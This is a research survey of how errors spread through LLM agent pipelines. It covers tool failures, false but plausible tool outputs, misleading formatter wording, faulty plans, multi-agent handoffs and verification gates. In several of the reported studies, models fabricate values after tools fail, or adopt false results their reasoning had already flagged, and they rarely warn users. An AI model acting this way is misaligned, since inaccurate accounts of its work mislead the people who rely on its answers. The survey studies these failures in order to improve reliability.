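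The declaration also worked when appended to the three framework prompts, but it was less effective there. CrewAI's fabrication rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the systems held back for testing, LlamaIndex's from 13.41% to 3.56%, and smolagents' from 12.06% to 5.81%. Ordinary code can also read the line. At least 99.69% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the responses that omitted the line were fabrications.

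The evidence has clear limits. Only one model went through the full set of tests, and three others ran under some of the prompts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels. The tools were stubs with fixed replies. The most important limit for practical use is that every tool in the test failed, so the results can't show how often the declaration would make a model write FAILED after a good reply.

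### Plausible but wrong results

A redacted balance is at least visibly unusable. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models replies that looked normal and contained a false value. They used three tools:

- For web search, a language model rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to support a wrong but plausible answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about the current one.
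- For a sub-agent that summarises documents, they replaced one headline claim with a false one. In one summary, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.
- For a program that runs code, they scaled every printed number up or down by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. A factor of 1.042 would turn the correct 0.432 in the revenue example into 0.450.

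The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which it appeared in a tool's reply. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
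| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting the false value can be reasonable. People use search because a model's memory goes out of date, and the rewriting had removed the right answer from the results, so further searches didn't reveal it. The override rate is better evidence of overreliance, and some cases are hard to defend. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II after reading the altered results. Models adopted the false value in 12.6% of search runs even when it was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor.

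The high rate for search fits an argument in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) that a code interpreter reports many mistakes as error messages, whereas a web search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. Larger models are not reliably better at resisting wrong results. In Yang and colleagues' tests, they generally adopted fewer false values, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite among very small models using a tool that classifies items in a network. Agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters agreed with the tool at least 96% of the time, compared with 60% for one with 1.5 billion.

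Models sometimes notice a problem with a tool's result and use it anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in the code-executor runs where the false number ended up in the answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs for one model and 96.0% for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, respectively. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user, or 1.5% when Muse Glimmer is excluded.

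The tool-calling format seems to make models more likely to accept false results in calculations. Six models adopted 40.2% of false outputs that arrived through a tool call, but only 1.8% of the same outputs when the user supplied them in the question. The models' access to tools also differed between the two conditions, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

These unsignalled errors also occur outside experiments. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven responded to at least one plausible mistake with a success status and a result that didn't match the request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large.

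### A correct result in misleading words

Some wrong answers come from the way a tool's result is described to the model, even though the tool itself worked. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines formatters, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model, in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses for an archive of 17,807 documents. The archive holds 4,772 documents matching the year 1920. The search tool fetched 20 of them, as its programmers intended, but the formatter introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". A solver could copy that number correctly and still mislead the user by saying there are 20 documents from 1920.

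Jeffries wrote 40 test cases, each with an incomplete and a clear description of the same result. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered from every description five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table shows how often answers contained an unsupported claim in the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading.

| What the incomplete wording left out | Incomplete wording | Clear wording |
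|---|---|---|
| The search covered only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| The list showed only some of the matches | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The number identified a document, not a page scan | 100% | 94% |

The first three rows resemble handoff errors, because the missing fact never reached the model. A second model that checks the answer against the same text can't recover that fact either. Three models acting as verifiers accepted false answers of these three kinds in all 90 trials with the incomplete wording, and rejected them in all 90 with the clear wording.

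The last row looks more like a solver error. The user asked for a scan number, but the reply contained only a document number, which the clear wording labeled "doc". The models usually presented it as a scan number anyway, and only 7 of 120 answers explained that the reply contained no scan number. So better wording can prevent one error caused by the formatter defect but barely affect another.

Jeffries chose cases already known to cause trouble, so the rates don't estimate how often such errors occur in use. The models also had to answer from a single reply and couldn't call another tool. The clear wording often included both the missing fact and an instruction, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the improvement can't be credited to the facts alone.

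### Does trusting tools more trade one error for another?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on people who work with automated aids distinguishes over-reliance from disuse, which false alarms often cause. A solver can also rely on a tool too much or too little, and its input may not show which mistake is the risk. In Soni's finance tasks, a model that expected a different share price was right to report the tool's figure, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, a model was wrong to give up its own answer for an equally surprising result.

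This suggests that telling a solver to trust its tools should make it ignore fewer correct results and accept more wrong ones. None of these experiments measured both effects of the same instruction, but there is evidence on each. The instruction to base the answer on the tool's value raised the fabrication rate from 8.43% to 13.95% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 6 to 17 points in three other models. A stricter version of the instruction gave 12.06%, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with emphasis.

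Describing the simulator's report as authoritative helped GPT-5.2 use correct values in the PHREEQC experiment. *When to Trust Tools?* tested a more selective approach on maths problems that models solve with Python code. If the model's average confidence in the code it had written was at least 0.96, the harness added a sentence to the model's reasoning that favoured believing the result. Otherwise, it added one that favoured reconsidering. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points in eight models. Accuracy was lower with thresholds that made the model always or never trust the tool.

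Instructions to be more suspicious of tool results provide a better test, because two teams measured their effect on both good and bad results. Yang and colleagues told the model in one prompt to compare each result with what it knows, and in another to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Dip and colleagues gave agents a catalogue whose API silently miscounted, for example by ignoring a search condition. Extra queries can reveal such errors, because the number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. If 120 records meet A and the API ignores B, both queries return 120, and the sum is 240 instead of 120.

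Suppose that a share q of tool results is wrong. If an instruction prevents b wrong answers per 100 wrong results, and loses c right answers per 100 correct results, it does more good than harm when

q × b > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (b + c).

| Instruction | Setting | b | c | Worthwhile if wrong results exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with own knowledge | Web search, six models | 7.8 | 3.3 | 30% |
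| Compare with own knowledge | Sub-agent, six models | 9.7 | 4.4 | 31% |
| Verify with more tool calls | Web search, six models | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Run the count check yourself | Catalogue, three GPT-5.6 models | 65.7 | 71.7 | 52% |
| Harness warns, model may decline to answer | Catalogue, three GPT-5.6 models | 42.4 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Harness warns, model may decline to answer | Catalogue, seven open models | 55.8 | 1.4 | 2% |

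The calculation is rough because it treats a wrong answer and a lost right answer as equally bad, and for Yang and colleagues' prompts it counts every false value the model did not adopt as a wrong answer prevented. Still, it shows that the trade-off can be severe. When the GPT-5.6 models had to run the count check themselves, their wrong answers under faults fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but their correct answers with a working API fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer. If 5% of results were wrong, giving a wrong answer would have to be about 21 times as bad as losing a correct one to justify the check.

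The trade-off does not always occur, however. With web search, the verification prompt did not lower accuracy, though it reduced adoption of false results only from 75.4% to 70.0%. With the sub-agent, accuracy on correct summaries rose by 1.8 points under the same prompt. With the code executor, both of Yang and colleagues' prompts reduced adoption by about nine points or more without lowering accuracy. *When Tools Lie* also found that two Claude models kept at least 96.6% accuracy with correct tool outputs in all four set-ups, including those that required checking.

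The most important factor seems to be whether the model has independent evidence that a result is wrong. When Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to invent values, false answers after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%. The instruction did not help when the tool silently returned partial data (38% before and 40% after). In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 accepted a false assignment from a tool in 14 of 24 cases in one run and 7 of 24 in another. In a separate run with a reliable second tool for checking, it accepted none of 96 false assignments and got all 48 correct ones right. The prompts differed between these runs, so the checking tool may not account for all of the improvement.

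Dip and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They used a language model as the judge, and their harness blocked any count the judge rejected. Under faults, 70.8% of the open models' answers were still wrong when the judge didn't have the results of the extra queries, compared with 6.1% when it did. With a working API, accuracy was about the same without the results (83.7%) as with them (81.7%). However, giving the judge the results rarely led to a right answer under faults. In 90.4% of the runs with both faults and the extra results, the agent ended by reporting that it couldn't determine the count.

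## How much damage does a faulty plan or first answer do?

In the revenue example, a plan that leaves out staff leads to a false growth rate of 12.5%, even though the database and the solver make no mistakes. If the solver receives only the two revenue figures and an instruction to calculate growth, it can't detect the omission because it has nothing to compare the figures with. If it also receives the user's question, as in ReWOO, it can detect that the question mentions employees and the evidence doesn't. But the headcounts are still missing, so it has to call another tool, report that it can't answer, or hallucinate them. A plan error can therefore cause a hallucination later in the pipeline.

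### How plans go wrong

*GNNVerifier* (2026), which describes a program for checking plans, sorts most plan errors into four types. A plan may use the wrong tool, leave out a necessary step, connect two incompatible tools (for example, by sending a picture to a calculator), or connect two compatible tools in a way that goes against the user's request. Simple code can catch incompatible tools like these by comparing data types, but a plan that only misses the point of the request runs without an error.

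A plan can also carry the wrong quantity forward. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to buy all the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus any extra cars needed to give each nephew the same number. GPT-5's plan calculated the number of extra cars, but its later steps priced only the cars in the picture. If the picture showed four cars at $10 each, the total after the user's 15% discount would be $34 instead of $51 for six, even if every tool worked perfectly.

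Checking that a plan is valid catches only some of these errors. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by a search procedure. After one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. The search procedure did 9.8 points better even on tasks where the language model never produced an invalid plan. Those tasks aren't a random sample, but many plans evidently passed the check even though they had unnecessary steps or steps in the wrong order.

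### Fixed plans and revised plans

Although plans often go wrong, revising them after each result does not always improve accuracy. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare ReWOO's fixed plans with ReAct's step-by-step loop. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO answered 42.4% correctly and ReAct 40.8%, and ReWOO used about a fifth as many tokens.

In a test where every tool replied "No evidence found," ReAct's accuracy fell by 40.8 points, to zero, while that of ReWOO, which follows a fixed plan, fell by 29.2 points, to 13.2%. Both did worse than GPT-3.5 without tools, which answered 37.8% of the questions correctly. ReAct tended to alternate between two failing tools until it ran out of room, which can't happen with a fixed plan. ReWOO's advantage in this test therefore probably came more from being guaranteed to stop than from having a better plan.

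Xu and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from each system to find out why ReWOO did slightly better even with working tools. A wrong answer could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning misled or strayed from the question | 76 | 51 |
| Wikipedia search found nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of room | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning and tool results correct, conclusion wrong | 3 | 11 |
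| Question ambiguous or answer key wrong | 17 | 17 |

ReWOO, with its fixed plans, strayed less than ReAct, but its solver more often drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Scaled to all 1,000 questions, this happened on about 6% of questions for ReWOO and 2% for ReAct. The plans also relied on guesses about what the tools would return. One plan looked up a person on Wikipedia and then told a language model to extract the person's age, which the page might not contain. Planning ahead is impractical in some tasks. For example, a planner that has to put a vase in a safe without knowing where the vase is would have to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room.

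ReWOO had no way to replan. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise in which the model writes a complete plan and replaces the rest of it only when a tool call fails. They compared this method with step-by-step planning on five sets of questions with four models. The two methods were within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but step-by-step planning typically used two to three times as many tokens. Step-by-step planning also still led to loops. Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 45.5% of the HotpotQA tasks when it planned step by step, compared with 5.9% when it planned ahead.

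These were well-defined questions about stable data. *AEROS* (2026) reports the opposite result for a robot task in which a part failed to align 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while replanning after every step succeeded in all 100. The fixed plan included no response to a misaligned part, so the result follows almost directly from the failure rate the experimenters chose.

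Both methods of revision work best when the tool signals the mistake. In one test in *Prefix Executability* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick received a plan but acted step by step. It attempted an invalid step in 190 of 200 runs and still completed the task in 138 of those, for example by looking up a contact's identifier after the system rejected a request to delete the contact without it. But in the revenue example, the plan that leaves out staff never produces a failed call, so Otani and colleagues' method would not replan, and a step-by-step agent would have to notice the omission without an error from the tools.

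Models also revise plans badly. In *PDEU-Bench*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write plans for everyday tasks and update them after every tool call. On average, 48% of the first plans met all six quality criteria, but only 10% of runs had every update meet the six separate criteria for updates. The measure for updates is harsh because one bad update fails the whole run. If a run had ten updates and each was good 80% of the time, only 11% of runs would pass.

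### Which errors do newer planners make?

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models in two main settings. In one, the model wrote the complete plan before seeing any results. In the other, it saw the steps and tool results so far and chose the next one to three actions. Gemini 3 Pro judged the plans against a reference solution, and its judgments matched human judgments in 92% of 720 cases. The table shows the share of cases with each kind of error for a newer and an older model.

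| | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next actions | GPT-4o, whole plan | GPT-4o, next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Leaves out a subtask or stops early | 2.9% | 0.8% | 33.5% | 2.7% |
| Breaks an instruction or constraint | 16.4% | 5.9% | 43.7% | 7.4% |
| Logic error, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3% | 16.3% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Misuses a tool | 2.3% | 8.2% | 15.2% | 16.7% |
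| Invents a fact, result or tool | 3.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| No errors | 74.5% | 77.4% | 19.5% | 57.6% |

In the next-action setting, logic errors were the most common kind for all 12 models, at 12.7% to 44.3%, and inventions were rare, at no more than 2.6%. In whole plans, inventions reached 32.8% for one Qwen model, partly because this category includes relying on results that aren't available yet.

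On the same 300 tasks, the models averaged 42.3% for whole plans and 76.1% for the next single action. This is weaker evidence for step-by-step planning than it seems, because a whole plan gives the model many more chances to go wrong. If a model had a 76.1% chance of getting each action right, independent of the others, it would get three in a row right 44% of the time, and the benchmark's tasks average about 12 steps. The gap is much smaller in stronger models. GPT-5 scored 80.0% for whole plans and 87.3% for the next action, while GPT-4o scored 27.7% and 73.7%.

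Irrelevant tools make whole plans worse. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten of them, GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. But they told their judge to fail any plan that used an added tool, so some of the failed plans might have worked. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but not with seven, and found misused tools in 17, such as a restaurant guide used to look up a celebrity.

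### Does a better plan give a better result?

The most direct way to measure the damage from a faulty plan is to correct the plan and change nothing else. Sun and colleagues did this on 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. A model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it, and the model revised it once. The same model then carried out both versions in the same environment.

| Model and collection | Correct plans, before and after | Task score, before and after |
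|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ToolSandbox | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, ToolSandbox | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ToolSandbox | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| GPT-4o, τ²-bench | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, τ²-bench | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ²-bench | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The ToolSandbox score measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a run resembles a reference run, so it isn't a success rate. The τ²-bench score is an average reward between 0 and 1. That reward rose by 0.03 to 0.07, but would have risen by 0.30 to 0.41 if every corrected plan had turned a failure into a success.

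Plan errors therefore did real damage, but much less than we would expect from the number of faulty plans. One likely reason is that the model can depart from a bad plan as it works and can fail even with a good one. Another is that the plan scores may exaggerate the improvement, because the models revised their plans to meet the same criteria the judge used to score them.

### A planner that answers the question

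In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) goes further and concludes that the planner matters more than any later agent. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the planner, executor and critic roles in eight pipelines. Each pipeline answered 673 multiple-choice questions from PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (school and entrance exams).

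The "planner" in this study answers the question instead of writing a plan. The executor receives the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own answer. The critic receives both answers and gives the final one. Barrak's planner error rate is therefore the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model in first place | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79% | 7.35% | 15.19% |
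| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.94% | 13.43% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 11.02% | 40.49% | 28.62% |

For Gemini, these rates are almost the same as when it worked alone (0.79%, 7.60% and 15.55%). They measure how hard the questions were for each model rather than how well it could divide up a task.

When the final answer is wrong, Barrak assigns the blame by a fixed rule:

- If the executor was right and the critic was wrong, the critic is to blame.
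- If the planner was right and the executor was wrong, the executor is to blame.
- In all other cases, the planner is to blame.

The published repair rates run from 1.27% to 10.01% for executors and from 2.66% to 5.20% for critics, and the harm rates from 0.25% to 1.90%. The repair rates look very low because they are shares of all the answers an agent handled, including correct ones that needed no repair. Barrak describes them as totals for all experiments, but they match the other results only if they come from the 2,104 AGIEval runs. Converted to counts, they give this picture:

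| Agent | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Executors and critics each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers that reached them. As executor, Claude repaired wrong answers in 79 of 789 runs (10.01%). If each planner made the same number of errors in each of its pipelines, Claude received about 161 wrong answers and repaired about half of them.

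Executors and critics changed 30 correct answers to wrong ones, so the rule can attribute at most 30 of the 228 wrong final answers to them. It attributes at least 198, or 87%, to the planner. But the rule would produce a similar result even if the later agents ignored the planner. If all three agents fail on the same hard question, the rule attributes the error to the planner, although a different first answer might not have changed the outcome.

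A fairer test is to change the model in one position and keep the others. Barrak's pipelines allow this comparison for the first and last positions, starting from three Gemini agents:

| Change | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers first | −3.0 points | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o answers last | −1.1 points | −0.8 | −2.9 |

The differences are small and the replacement models aren't the same, so the comparison doesn't show which position matters more. Barrak's text also gives a higher LogiQA score for the pipeline with GPT-4o last than the results table does, which would turn the 2.9-point loss into a slight gain. The comparison does show that a weaker first agent need not be especially damaging. Strong later agents can even make up for a very poor first agent. GPT-4o got 40% of its first answers on AGIEval wrong, yet final accuracy was 90.9% when Claude and Gemini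 followed it, compared with 77.2% when two more GPT-4o agents did.

Barrak also attributes gains of up to 36 points over simple pipelines to structured handoffs, in which the system checks each agent's output and passes it on in a fixed format. The largest gain was for three Claude agents on PythonIO, from 61.4% to 97.6%. On LogiQA, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8.

The handoff can't explain most of that 36-point gain. In the structured pipelines, Claude's first answers on PythonIO were 96.1% correct before any handoff, whereas Claude working alone scored 53.5%. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the way the program read the answers.

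The simple PythonIO pipelines also give the clearest evidence that the first agent does not decide the outcome. All three that ended with Gemini scored 99.2%, whichever model came first. The three that ended with GPT-4o scored between 71.7% and 73.2%, even when Gemini, which scored 99.2% on its own, answered first.

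## What happens to a wrong value as later agents build on it?

The later agents in Barrak's pipelines had the original question, so they could answer it again if the first answer was wrong. Many pipelines pass on less information. If an agent receives only a finished text stating that revenue per employee was 0.450 million, it can use the figure or leave it out, but it can't check it against the headcount.

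Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a financial pipeline of this kind and followed known errors through it. They argue that an early error changes form at each handoff and becomes harder to detect, so checks should come early. Their checks removed most of the errors, but the evidence for checking early is weaker than they suggest.

### From a wrong cost to an approved report

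The pipeline has four agents. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings with the US financial regulator. The Analyst calculates yearly changes and ratios using only the Researcher's text. The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency without seeing the filings.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher gives $71.2 billion.

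| Agent | What the agent writes | What a checker needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The cost was $71.2 billion | The figure in the filing |
| Analyst | The cost rose by 8.3% | Both years' figures and the calculation |
| Writer | Supply problems pushed the cost up by 8.3% to $71.2 billion | The same, plus evidence about supply problems |
| Reviewer | The analysis is sound | The same as for the Writer |

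The Writer's explanation is a new false claim. If the 8.3% was calculated correctly from the wrong figure, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion. The true cost would then have fallen by 4%, so the Writer explained a rise that did not happen.

The handoffs carry plain text, with no sources and no indication of how sure an agent was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an uncertain decision can look reliable once a module passes it on without its uncertainty. The paper measures how well different handoffs preserve the original uncertainty, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An answer with a numerical uncertainty score reached 0.667, and one with a verbal description of the uncertainty reached 0.785.

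A calculation can also make an error easier to notice. If this year's figure is too high by a fraction e and true growth is g, the calculated growth is (1 + g)(1 + e) − 1. With true growth of 5%, a figure that is 15% too high gives growth of about 21%, and one that is 40% too high gives 47%. A reader who would accept the dollar amount might well question the growth rate.

### Does the error become harder to detect?

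To measure this, Singh and Pawar used FinanceBench, a collection of 150 questions about company filings with answers from experts. They dropped ten questions that had no suitable numbers and ran the other 140 through the pipeline, with GPT-4o-mini in all four roles. As soon as the Researcher had finished, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing figure is 12.8% too high, just outside this range.)

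Two detectors then examined each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which acted as a financial auditor and had no access to the right answers. The other was a program that compared the numbers with FinanceBench's answers and evidence and with the Researcher's original text. The last column of the table shows how many of the injected numbers were still in the text in a separate run without checks, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four roles.

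| Output of | GPT-4o detects | Program detects | Either detects | Wrong number still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 60.7% |

Singh and Pawar read the fall in detection from 72.0% to 50.9% as a loss of detectability, but much of it may come from errors that agents dropped from the text. Their detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, including the dropped ones. Dividing GPT-4o's rates by the shares of errors still present gives 74%, 66%, 81% and 84%, so detection of the remaining errors doesn't fall overall. This calculation is rough because the two runs used different models and GPT-4o could sometimes detect an error from a derived figure after the original number had gone. The clearest evidence of a real loss of detectability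 is at the first handoff, where GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 11.6 points and the share of errors still present fell by only 4.6.

The same problem affects the 82 errors (23.7%) that neither detector found in the final report. Singh and Pawar say that these errors survived undetected, but some may no longer have been in the report. In at least 15 cases, the detectors found an error in the Researcher's text, missed it in the Analyst's and found it again later. Singh and Pawar also write that every error was detectable at the first stage, but the detectors missed about eight there and found them only in later outputs.

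Their theoretical model has four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. It assigns them by position in the pipeline, so an error counts as narrative once it has passed the Writer, whatever form it takes. In practice, a Writer often copies a dollar amount unchanged, which may be why the program still detected two thirds of the errors at the end. But if a report keeps the 8.3% and drops the $71.2 billion, a search for the injected number finds nothing, even though the false conclusion is still there.

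### Why are wrong dollar amounts harder to catch?

A model without the filings can only judge whether a number is plausible and fits the rest of the text. Singh and Pawar gave four models the Researcher's altered output, where the errors should be easiest to find.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
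| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 87.0% |

All four caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts. An operating margin of 13% instead of 5% is suspicious for many companies, but a cost of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion is believable for a company of Boeing's size.

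The injection method probably exaggerates the difference. Adding 3 to 12 percentage points to a margin of 5% changes it by 60% to 240% of its value, while the dollar amounts changed by at most 40%. A fairer comparison would change both by the same proportion. Singh and Pawar also give no false-alarm rates for these models, so a model could have scored well partly by flagging more numbers of every kind.

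They call the results a structural ceiling and estimate that even Qwen would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report. They didn't test this but applied the decline they had measured with GPT-4o, so the estimate also includes errors that had disappeared.

### One check at the end or a gate at every handoff

The next experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no check. In the second, a number-matching program ran after the Reviewer and could detect errors but not correct them. The third used the same program as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong number, it added a note with the correct figure and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

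| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates at handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value survives | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Correct value replaces it | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 12.7% | 15.3% | 29.8% |
| Reports without injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates reduced the number of surviving errors from 210 to 56, a far larger drop than chance could explain. The end check provides almost no evidence about timing because it ran after the last agent had finished and couldn't change the report. Its eight-error difference from the pipeline without checks is probably variation between runs. Singh and Pawar conclude that when to check matters more than whether to check, but their comparison also changes the number of checks and whether any agent can act on the result.

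The missing condition is one in which a check at the end sends the report back with the correct figures. Such a check could have sent back many errors, because the program still detected 67.1% of them after the Reviewer in the first experiment. Early gates do have an advantage in principle. If a gate corrects the $71.2 billion before the Analyst starts, nobody has to find and redo the 8.3% and the explanation built on it. The experiment doesn't show how large that advantage is.

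Without any check, 136 of the 346 errors disappeared before the final report, and in about two thirds of these cases the correct value had replaced the wrong one. This is surprising, since the later agents never saw the filings. Singh and Pawar don't explain it. Perhaps the Researcher's text sometimes gave the same figure twice and the program changed only one copy, or the model remembered the figure from its training.

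A gate can also catch an error without getting the right number into the report. In 87 of the 266 cases that a gate caught (32.7%), the wrong value disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the loss in quality to these gaps. Reports scored 0.51 points lower with gates than with the end check. However, the end-check version scored 0.28 points higher than the version with no check, although nothing in it could have improved the reports. The gated version scored only 0.23 points below the version with no check, which is less than that unexplained difference.

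The gates also had the advantage of checking numbers against a benchmark's reference values. A company's pipeline may not have these, and would have to find the right figure in the filings before checking a number.

### Did the first gate do most of the work?

Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate because it flagged 75.4% of the errors, while all three together flagged only 76.9%. But flagging an error doesn't remove it, and after the first gate the Analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the wrong numbers, compared with 92.2% without checks. The largest drop came after the second gate, to 24.6% in the Writer's output. Singh and Pawar didn't test the first gate alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

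The 70.2% may be because the Analyst ignored many of the notes, or because it mentioned the wrong number in order to reject it. A program that searches for the wrong number will count a sentence stating that the cost was $63.1 billion and not $71.2 billion.

This kind of miscount led Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, to withdraw an earlier claim that agents spread errors when they all see each other's outputs. In a later version of the experiment, sharing outputs seemed to raise the error rate by 20 percentage points when three judge models counted every mention of a wrong value, but there was no detectable rise when they counted only values that an agent asserted as its own. Of 50 outputs from agents that had seen a teammate's wrong travel destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it. No person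 has checked these labels yet, and the agents' instructions encouraged them to report discrepancies. If the Analyst behaved similarly in the financial pipeline, the gates worked better than the 70.2% suggests.

### Why multiplying the escape rates fails

Singh and Pawar use the share of errors that each gate missed to predict survival. These escape rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and their product is

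0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

They interpret the 89.3% as the share of errors that are nearly impossible to recover from once they are part of a narrative. But each rate is a share of all 346 errors, and few were left to find by the third gate.

| Gate after | Flagged, of all 346 | Wrong numbers present in the text | Flagged, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
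| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column is again approximate. It suggests that errors become harder for the program to find in the Writer's prose, but that the third gate still catches over 40% of the errors it could find, not 10.7%.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the gates miss errors independently. If they did, at least one gate would have flagged 89.4% of the errors, but the gates flagged only 76.9%, so 80 errors passed all three instead of the expected 37. Of the 85 errors that the first gate missed, the other two caught five, compared with the roughly 48 expected if the gates were independent.

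The likely reason is that all three gates are the same program with the same reference values. If the program can't match a number because one text gives it as 71200 and another as $71.2 billion, it may fail at every handoff. In the extreme case, the program would never catch 23% of errors and would always catch the rest. Three gates would then miss 23% of errors, the same as one gate, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would give 1.2%.

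Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Suppose each gate accepts a wrong answer with probability α, which is higher for some errors than for others. The share of wrong answers that passes k gates is the average of α^k, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α whenever α varies and there is more than one gate. Errors that pass the first gate tend to have a high α, so they are also likely to pass the next. In one of Han's simulated examples, half of the answers are wrong at the start and a gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. After five gates, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the gates were independent. The financial pipeline shows the same pattern. Adding a different kind of check would probably help more than adding another copy of the same gate.

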